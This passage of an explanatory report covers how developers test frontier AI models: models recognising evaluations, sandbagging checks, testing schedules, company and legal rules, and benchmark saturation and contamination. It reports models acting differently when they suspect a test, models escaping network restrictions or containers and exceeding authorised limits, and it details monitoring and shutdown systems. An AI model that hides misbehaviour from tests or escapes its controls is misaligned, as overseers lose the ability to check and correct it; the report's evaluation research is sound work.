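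AISI took its real transcripts from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Suitable records are hard to find for other threats. Comparing real transcripts with test transcripts can also mislead if the two sets differ in some irrelevant way. For example, if one model produced most of the test transcripts and another most of the real ones, a judge could tell them apart by style alone. *EvalDetectBench* corrects for this difference in models.

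The remaining method uses probes, the simple classifiers described in the previous section, to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained them on six models. For each model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Probes can reveal a distinction that the model never writes down. But a probe may respond to formatting, such as the lettered options of an exam question, and the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the aspect of awareness measured.

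### The newest rates

Anthropic's most recent figures are based on its models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more for each model, taken from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The shares are listed here in order of release.

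| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The models may have recognised more tests than these shares suggest, because a transcript scores 5 or less if the model's awareness is unconnected to any choice it makes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also *voiced* suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

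cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair. If the 43% consists mostly of cases where the model declined something it would have declined anyway, the audit is still informative. If it consists of cases where the model would otherwise have done harm, the audit's reassuring results are badly inflated. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic did say that the effects on behaviour appeared to be modest.

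Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. Anthropic also concedes that its measures of awareness are imperfect, according to Business Standard.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. For the stray-password test, the developer might start from a recorded repair job, with its dead ends and badly named files, and add only the password. Using working code storage and real software tools avoids the contradictions that simulated replies tend to contain.

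AISI's distinction helps a developer decide what to fix. The developer can run ordinary tasks from real use inside the test environment and measure the model's suspicion again. If suspicion stays high, the environment is causing it. If it falls to the level of real use, the dangerous task was causing it, and better servers won't help much.

The benefit of making tests more realistic is hard to isolate. Anthropic's recent system cards describe more realistic tests, but the share of its transcripts with consequential awareness rose over the same period. Awareness might have risen further without the improvements, so the rise doesn't show that they failed. Running the old and new versions of a scenario on the same model would allow a fair comparison.

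Researchers have better measured the effects of another remedy, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and rerunning the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's results from trying this on that model. Anthropic found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and limited effects on its other evaluations. It included a biology knowledge test, so the result is some evidence against sandbagging there. The evidence is weak because the method reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness.

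Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation for the increases. The model may spot misuse partly by reasoning about whether a request is a test. If so, it would reason the same way about a real criminal's request, and the original results would still be valid. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to check.

Some researchers exclude transcripts in which a model mentions a test. Anthropic did this when choosing the main case studies for one of its audits, but says the precaution is far from enough.

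To check for sandbagging, a developer can compare a model's score with a prediction based on its scores on related tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that across ten earlier models, success in the replica network rose steadily with scores on ordinary programming and system administration, and that predictions from those scores were typically off by about eight percentage points. If the predicted success rate for a new model is 55% but it reaches the file server in only 30% of attempts, the 25-point shortfall is about three times the typical error, and testers should read the transcripts before accepting the result.

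A shortfall can have several causes. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it gave up early, but a refusal or a broken tool would produce much the same scores. The comparison also fails if the model underperforms on the related tasks, so the developer should choose ones that the model has little reason to fail, such as repairing customers' software. A real gap in ability can look like sandbagging when the dangerous task needs a skill that the ordinary ones don't. Further training can help to separate these explanations, within the limits described in the previous section.

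### Whether realism can keep pace

The pessimistic argument is that models keep getting better at detecting tests while testers improve their simulations. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at this than the last, and that an environment realistic enough for one may look artificial to the next. In a statement quoted in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic also expects the difficulty to grow. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found test awareness in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

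However, a test can still be useful if the model sometimes recognises it. By the formula above, cutting recognition from 90% to 50% would raise the observed rate from 2% to 10%, against a true rate of 20%. OpenAI still wants test environments to be as realistic as possible, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

Realism will probably remain useful in tests of everyday conduct, where developers have plenty of genuine sessions to copy. It looks much less promising for catastrophic scenarios, which have no ordinary use to resemble. For those, developers could instead aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic encourages this in its document on Claude's intended character, and cheema argues that it would keep tests useful even as models became more aware of being tested. The Fable 5.2 result is tentative, but it suggests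 that the newest models may be moving away from that goal.

Anthropic responds that a safety argument should not rest on behavioural tests alone. The *Risk Report* gives four grounds for thinking that its models have no severe hidden misalignment that is present across most situations: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that two of these grounds make such misalignment "unlikely", the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". The report argues separately that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm if that conclusion is wrong.

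This is a sensible way to build the case, but the case is weaker if the grounds can fail together. If three independent checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. But if all three rely on behaviour that the model changes whenever it suspects a test, that figure could be close to 20%. Experience with earlier models has the same weakness, because it comes partly from how those models behaved in tests. An examination of the training process depends much less on test behaviour.

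Anthropic has already changed its conclusion once because of evidence from outside the planned tests. In September, it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check how independent the grounds are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's reasoning but not test its models for awareness.

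## Which tests run at each stage, before and after release

Developers test a model throughout its life because a test can only influence decisions they have not yet made. Suppose the developer in the running example first tries its break-in task a week before launch, and the model reaches the file server in nine attempts out of ten. The developer can still postpone the launch, but its engineers may have been using the model for two months by then, and an intruder could have copied the weights at any point.

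The table shows a typical schedule. The time for post-training comes from the Frontier Model Forum, and the other times are rough guides.

| Stage | Version tested | Main tests | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Earlier models and small experimental ones | Forecasts from past scores and planned computing power | Days | Whether to start, what data to leave out, how well to guard the run |
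| Pre-training | Checkpoints of the base model | Perplexity and quick automated benchmarks | Hours per checkpoint | Continue, investigate or tighten security |
| Post-training | Later checkpoints and a low-refusal model | Expert questions, simulated tasks, red teaming | A few days to a couple of weeks | Which safeguards the model needs |
| Before internal use | The version staff will use, with its tools | Tests of propensity and of the monitoring | Days to weeks | Who may use it, for what, and under what supervision |
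| Before release | The finished product, plus the low-refusal model | Attacks on the safeguards, outside testing, checks that earlier results still hold | Two weeks or more | Release, restrict or hold back |
| After release | The product as customers now use it | Quick repeats, and tests of new features and attacks | Hours to weeks | Repair, restrict or reassess in full |

### Risks that begin before release

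Ordinary users generally can't misuse a model until its release gives them access, so the developer can leave the final tests of its public filters until the product is nearly ready. The Forum likewise thinks developers can wait until close to release to address misuse by people with few resources.

Theft can happen much earlier. A model with strong hacking skills is worth stealing even half-finished, so the developer needs to know about those skills while it still has time to improve its security.

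A model that acts on its own can also do harm before it has any customers. Staff may connect it to company systems that the public can't reach. At OpenAI, models used internally can have access to the internal messaging service, code repositories and a wider part of the internet, according to the Chinese news site IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July breach of Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. A developer that tests only at release would never test such a model.

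The Forum also recommends early attention to deception, because a model that can deceive its testers could undermine every later assessment.

Some developers plan to release cautiously and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This can work for harms that build up gradually. If people start using a hosted model for romance scams, the developer may see complaints rise and tighten its filters within days. This approach works much less well for sudden harm, because one attacker might get everything they need within hours of release.

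### Forecasts when a developer plans a run

Before a training run starts, the developer can only estimate what the new model will be able to do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies behind the leaders, recommends estimating this with scaling laws, equations that relate a model's score to the computing power used to train it.

Suppose our developer's last three models used 1, 4 and 16 units of computing power, and reached the file server in 2%, 6% and 16% of attempts. The odds of success roughly tripled with each fourfold increase in computing power. If that continues, a model trained with 64 units will succeed about 36% of the time, below the developer's 50% line. But three models are not much evidence, and if the odds rose fivefold this time, the success rate would be about 49%, just under the line. The developer should therefore have the stronger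 protections ready before it starts the run.

The METR template would also require the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before it scales up its leading model. The safety case has to show that the next increase in computing power won't take the model past a danger threshold without the matching protections in place, and a third party has to approve it. This is demanding because the developer has to make its case for a model that doesn't exist yet, but the decision comes when stopping is easiest.

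Large developers have too many runs under way to do this for all of them. According to the Forum, some skip the full assessment for models below a set amount of computing power. They make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, which can be dangerous at a modest size. Developers also look for signs that a run will produce an unusual jump in capability, such as a new architecture, a new type of input, or plans to make the model the company's main product.

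### Early signs during pre-training

Once training begins, the developer can test each checkpoint for early signs of a jump in ability, using measurements that need few resources. The Forum calls these measurements leading indicators. They include perplexity scores and simple benchmarks, and some developers have started to display them on live dashboards.

Comparing scores with earlier runs is more useful than looking at any single score. If our developer's new model predicts security code as well a third of the way through training as last year's model did at the end, the developer has good reason to investigate. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. If closer tests confirm a worrying jump, the developer can strengthen security for the rest of the run, give fewer people access, and add protections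 before staff start using the model.

Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for such indicators during pre-training, when pre-training ends, and before release. Meta's policy calls for an initial set of tests on a first checkpoint. METR found that nine of twelve companies' policies include some commitment on when or how often to test.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. РБК-Украина reports that the company considers perplexity the closest available approximation to a model's "IQ" and would combine it with other tests. The proposal's first requirement would be evidence that the developer can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

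Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it throughout pre-training. But it is an average over a lot of text, so a dangerous specialist skill could improve without changing it much. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of what happens in post-training.

### Why one checkpoint's result may not hold for the next

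Developers run most of their demanding tests during post-training, on a low-refusal model made from a recent checkpoint. Training usually continues while the testers work, so the developer has a newer model by the time they finish.

The difference can be large, as UK AISI found with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Long tasks are especially sensitive to small improvements because gains at each step compound.

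Later training can also make a model look safer without reducing its ability. The model may learn to refuse more requests, or to recognise more tests, as happened in the experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied. A low score on a late checkpoint may therefore be harder to interpret than the same score on an early one.

Repeating every test on the final version would take too long, so a developer can use quick tests to decide which ones to repeat. Suppose a checkpoint from three weeks before launch reached the file server in 41% of attempts at the break-in task and scored 62% on an automated security benchmark. The finished model scores 68% on that benchmark. If each extra benchmark point has usually come with a rise of about 1.5 points on the break-in task, the finished model should succeed about 50% of the time. That is the threshold, so the developer should repeat the break-in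 task. If the benchmark score had risen by only one point, the developer could probably rely on the earlier result.

### The review before internal use

Before employees start using a model, the developer has to consider both what it can do and what it might do with their access. It is useful for testers to give the model realistic engineering jobs, with the tools that staff will have, and check whether it uses stray passwords, disables logging or alters the code that trains its successor. They should also stage harmless attempts at such behaviour and measure how many the monitoring system catches.

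OpenAI tightened monitoring at this stage after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement-learning runs, and did not cover all training and other use involving tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is false.

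An agent with hacking skills can do a lot in an hour, so it also matters how quickly staff can stop one. IT Home reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

By November, OpenAI had divided its process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This order makes sense, but a dangerous-capability test is itself a kind of internal use, and testers have to run it before they know how capable the model is. Until then, their best guide is the forecast. Our developer expected a success rate of 36% but could not rule out 49%, so it should isolate the first test as though the model would succeed 49% of the time.

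### The decision to release

By the final stage, the developer should already know roughly what the model can do. The remaining work is mostly to attack the finished product's safeguards, repeat any capability tests whose results may be outdated after later training, and give outside evaluators time to look for what the developer missed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) starts with automated tests whose pass marks the company sets in advance. A low score can help rule out a new level of danger. A high score doesn't prove the model has reached that level, so OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as expert red teaming and more expensive outside evaluations. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

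The people who run the tests should not also decide on the release, since they may be under pressure from the project's schedule. The Forum reports that most leading developers keep assessment teams separate from development teams, and that designated people with the authority to stop a launch typically make the final decision. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

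At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another body that oversees the company. This extra check is sensible because a company can almost always make that argument and will be tempted to.

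OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better way to deal with political influence campaigns than testing before release, because the campaigns depend on how many accounts work together and what they do with the output. A laboratory test of one model would show little of either.

### What should trigger another test

After release, the developer needs rules for when to test again, and the reason for retesting should determine which test it repeats. If somebody publishes a new way to get past the filters, the model's ability is unchanged. The developer can repeat its safeguard tests with the new method, often within hours. If it connects the model to a web browser, the ability may have changed, and it should repeat the break-in task with the browser. Wider access can change the threat model itself. For example, once customers can train their own versions, the developer has to test how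 much harmful ability such training would add and whether the refusals survive it. (Reports of real misuse can also prompt new tests, which the next section discusses.)

Computing power and elapsed time are useful triggers for testing because they don't depend on anybody noticing a specific problem. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no measure of how much they added. The METR template uses the same two figures. The South Korean company Naver aims to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

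The size of the step makes a considerable difference. The number of tests that a total increase G will trigger, with one test for every f-fold step, is the whole-number part of

log G / log f

If a model's computing power grows tenfold, a developer that tests after every fourfold increase runs one test, at 4 times the original computing power, because the next is not due until 16 times. By the end, the model has 2.5 times the computing power it had when last tested. A developer that tests after every twofold increase runs three tests, at 2, 4 and 8 times, so its model ends with only 1.25 times the computing power it had when last tested. The two extra tests allow the second developer to use a smaller safety margin below its threshold.

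Testing at fixed intervals protects less when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute as its example of an ordinary year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first, after a threefold increase. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months. If a developer relied on the six-month limit alone, effective compute would then rise ninefold between tests. Testing after a fourfold increase or six months, whichever comes first, avoids this problem.

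### The companies' rules and the EU Code

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the Code's rules on timing with those of three companies that have signed it. The entries for the Code and Google DeepMind, and part of OpenAI's entry, come from METR's collection of policies.

| Rules | When a full assessment is due | What leads to another | Models used only internally |
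|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Published analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model could pose significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Before it releases any frontier model | A significant change in how people can use the model, or an unexpected jump in ability | Covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do |
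| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | For the first release of a new frontier model | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Tests may follow the end of a training run |
| EU Code | At least before the model goes on the market | Developments that materially undermine the case for acceptable risk | Lighter tests throughout the model's life |

The rules are less alike than these summaries make them look. Anthropic's deadlines are for publishing an analysis, and its policy no longer has the fourfold rule or any other fixed interval for running the tests. The 30 days for an internal model start when Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff might use it for some time before then. Each Risk Report covers models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. A modest update released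 just after that date might not appear in a report for almost seven months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers more kinds of change. It applies when the company turns on customer fine-tuning, publishes weights or adds significant features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. But OpenAI leaves itself more freedom than the Code does over tests between full assessments. Under the Code, signatories "will continuously" assess risks, with lighter tests at suitable trigger points. OpenAI writes in its own document for meeting the Code that it "may from time to time" run these lighter tests, wording that would allow a company to run none for a year.

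The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months on each signatory's most capable models. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's definition. The second exception saves work when a replacement is imminent, but if the launch is delayed, the old model may go longer without a review.

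Google DeepMind commits to assessing later versions of a model until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Stopping then is reasonable if the newer model has the same safeguards, since an attacker would normally prefer the newer model, but less reasonable if the older model stays on sale with weaker safeguards.

### What California and EU law require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish summaries of the assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so the testing a developer must legally carry out and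 report depends on what its framework promises.

The law also covers models that a company has not released. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give officials early notice of a problem like the one OpenAI had in July, but the public may not see them.

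Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Signatories to the more detailed Code promise to draw out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, to guard against sandbagging, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code therefore covers decisions made during training, although the lighter tests it calls for at that stage don't have to meet the same technical standard as the full ones.

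### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI applied stricter rules straight away. From then on, it required monitoring whenever anybody ran Astra with tools, including outside training and formal tests.

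On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied the behaviour of smaller runs. Some work on Astra continued because it met the new security requirements, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still waiting.

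It is hard to judge from outside whether this followed OpenAI's own policy. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard. OpenAI wrote stronger requirements in the weeks after the July breach and says that only work that met them went ahead. A company that writes the standard after finding the danger can choose one it is able to meet, so outside reviewers should check whether the standard is strict enough.

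Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. In February, critics said the company had not put in place the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI answered that those protections applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said this model had not demonstrated. OpenAI would find it much harder to use that defence for the models in the July incident, which reportedly operated by themselves for days.

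On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing Astra two days later, at first to a limited group of organisations and with stronger safeguards.

The rating came 25 days after the warning, longer than the couple of weeks the Forum expects a detailed capability test to take. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before tightening its rules, the old rules would have applied to Astra during those 25 days. Capability thresholds work best when reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the protections.

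Despite the new controls, a research model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT Home, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The problem was the model's own propensity, so more filters against malicious customers would not have fixed it. OpenAI continued to release security products. Its *Safety* news page lists the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, on 5 November.

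OpenAI stopped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, which is encouraging given its strong commercial reasons to go ahead. The September incident is more troubling because it happened during training, a month after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation for that stage.

### How much time and access outside testers need

Outside testers complain that developers bring them in too late and show them too little. The developer in the running example wanted 300 attempts at the break-in task. If each attempt takes up to eight hours, the full set needs up to 2,400 hours of running time, or five days with 20 copies of the network in use at once. An outside team with a one-week window might have only two days left to connect its software, improve its prompts and read the transcripts. If it found a broken tool on the fourth day, it would not have time to rerun the full set.

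Developers have several reasons to keep testing windows short. The final version may not exist until shortly before launch, and every week of delay gives competitors time to catch up. Sharing a low-refusal model is also dangerous, because each additional team with access increases the risk of theft or leaks, and some test results would themselves help an attacker. For a model such as Astra, OpenAI now requires strict isolation and constant monitoring even for its own tests, which makes it harder to let outsiders test freely.

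The security concerns justify controlling where outside testers work and what they can take away, but not limiting them to a few days. A developer could let testers prepare tasks on an earlier low-refusal checkpoint, inside its secure systems, and save the last week for a shorter check of the final model. UK AISI worked on an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so this is feasible. The final model may behave differently from the checkpoint, but testers would at least know which results to repeat.

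Commercial pressure is a weaker excuse because the company sets its own launch date. If it can't wait, it can start with a limited release and widen access when the testers have finished. Either way, its system card should state how many days the testers had, which version they used, whether refusals were reduced, and whether the company could veto what they published.

The companies promise different amounts of outside scrutiny. In its two frameworks, OpenAI says it may use outside evaluators, or will in some cases when they are available and it is feasible. The EU Code goes further and calls for independent evaluators to test a model, unless it is similar to one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified team.

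Anthropic's policy has the most detailed procedure, but it covers reviews of the company's Risk Reports and doesn't guarantee that reviewers can test the model themselves. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish their comments, so the company may decide before they finish. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the review before it decides.

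This review is required only if a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic said that the company had met this threshold but Claude Mythos 5.2 had not, which makes the condition unclear. If Anthropic applies the condition to each model separately, its next report might not need an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in either case.

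## How tests go out of date and how they are replaced

Retesting a model on schedule helps little if the test no longer works. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps its replica network for two years. By then, its models might reach the file server every time, or they might have learned the route from a former employee's blog post. An update might have broken one of the machines, or real intruders might have switched to techniques the replica doesn't cover. A test can go out of date in any of these four ways, and the score alone may not show which.

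| Problem | What testers notice | How they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them | Strong and very strong models get nearly the same score | Give them harder items and see whether the scores spread out |
| Contamination: items or answers are in the training data | A model solves items that should be nearly impossible | Ask it to recite parts of an item it hasn't been shown |
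| Faulty items | Strong models keep failing the same items, or pass with incomplete answers | Have experts solve the items and read the scoring rules |
| Changed attacks or tools | Old attacks fail against most models while new ones succeed | Compare the set with attacks from recent contests |

### Tests that models outgrew

LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers can't be found with a web search, models reached human level within a year. OpenAI used both sets to assess biological capabilities.

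Once a model scores as well as experts on a test, its developer can no longer argue that the model knows less than an expert. A test can therefore stop supporting a decision to release a model well before it stops measuring progress, because better models can still score higher until the test is saturated.

Hacking tests followed a similar course. Anthropic began its cybersecurity testing in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored about 17% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100%, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Cybench was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", according to AI World. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, says that his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human help. He told Axios that by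 late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because Armadin sells an alternative to the benchmarks, but the Cybench scores support it.

Saturated tests can also hide differences in dangerous capabilities between models. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Claude Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this as one reason the two models looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks.

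METR's software suite no longer has enough hard tasks. Only five are meant to take a skilled person 16 hours or more, so if a model completes three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is in a test of ordinary coding, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, writes a repair, and passes if the repair works under hidden checks. OpenAI published the set in 2024, used it to track abilities relevant to its *Preparedness Framework*, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

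OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company found the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answer key and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. This method can prove that a model has seen a problem, but not that it hasn't, because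 a model may benefit from something it can't recite.

A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic improved its checks on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found 11 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but the rerun was needed to show that the effect was so small.

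Contamination makes a model look more dangerous on a test of ability, because it can give answers it couldn't have worked out. On a test of safeguards, it makes the model look safer, because the developer may have trained it to refuse those exact prompts. Developers have less reason to look for contamination in safeguard tests, so outsiders should check for it there first.

### Two audits of faulty items

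OpenAI also checked whether faulty problems were causing the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name, or an unrequested feature.

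Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown could easily have looked like a limit on the models' ability.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. A review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

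The faults could raise scores as well as lower them. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

The first audit examined only problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding weak checks. Testers of dangerous capabilities should also audit a sample of the passes. If the replica network accepted any code of the right length, the developer might conclude that a harmless model could break in, and an audit of failed attempts would not reveal the mistake.

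Audits are expensive. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks requires 1,430 reviews, which would cost $143,000 if each review took an hour and engineers were paid $100 an hour. AI agents can do much of the work, but they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, so they are better used to choose what people should read.

### When attacks and tools change

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard ranked models by how many seriously harmful replies they gave to 1,000 prompts from ten full-time red-teamers. Scale lists it as deprecated as of January 2025. A likely reason is the age of the attacks. Each was a single message, and the red-teamers had trained mostly with Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models had already replaced.

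Attackers keep changing their methods. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI security company Gray Swan, warns that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A model could resist every prompt in a set from 2024 and still be vulnerable to these passages.

The software around a test also goes out of date. Anthropic had to update its version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to work with models that let testers adjust how much they reason. Containment may need replacing even sooner. Slater told Axios that models in his company's tests try to escape their containers with whatever keys they can find, so an environment that held last year's model may fail to contain a newer one.

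### What Anthropic has dropped

Anthropic's system cards show how quickly a list of tests can change. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 covered Cybench and hacking challenges in five categories. By September 2026, the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 featured none of these tests and four different ones for hacking, including ExploitGym. The table lists other changes.

| Test | What happened to it | Reason |
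|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research tasks | Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1 | Recent models had beaten the best human scores |
| Designing DNA that evades the checks of companies that make it to order | Anthropic will drop it from future cards | The score may not show whether the designs would work |
| Running an online influence campaign | Anthropic ran it but called the result inconclusive | The test appears saturated, and its targets are simulated |
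| LAB-Bench, weapons knowledge questions, creative biology | In the May 2025 card but not among the biology tests of September 2026 | Probably saturation, at least for LAB-Bench |

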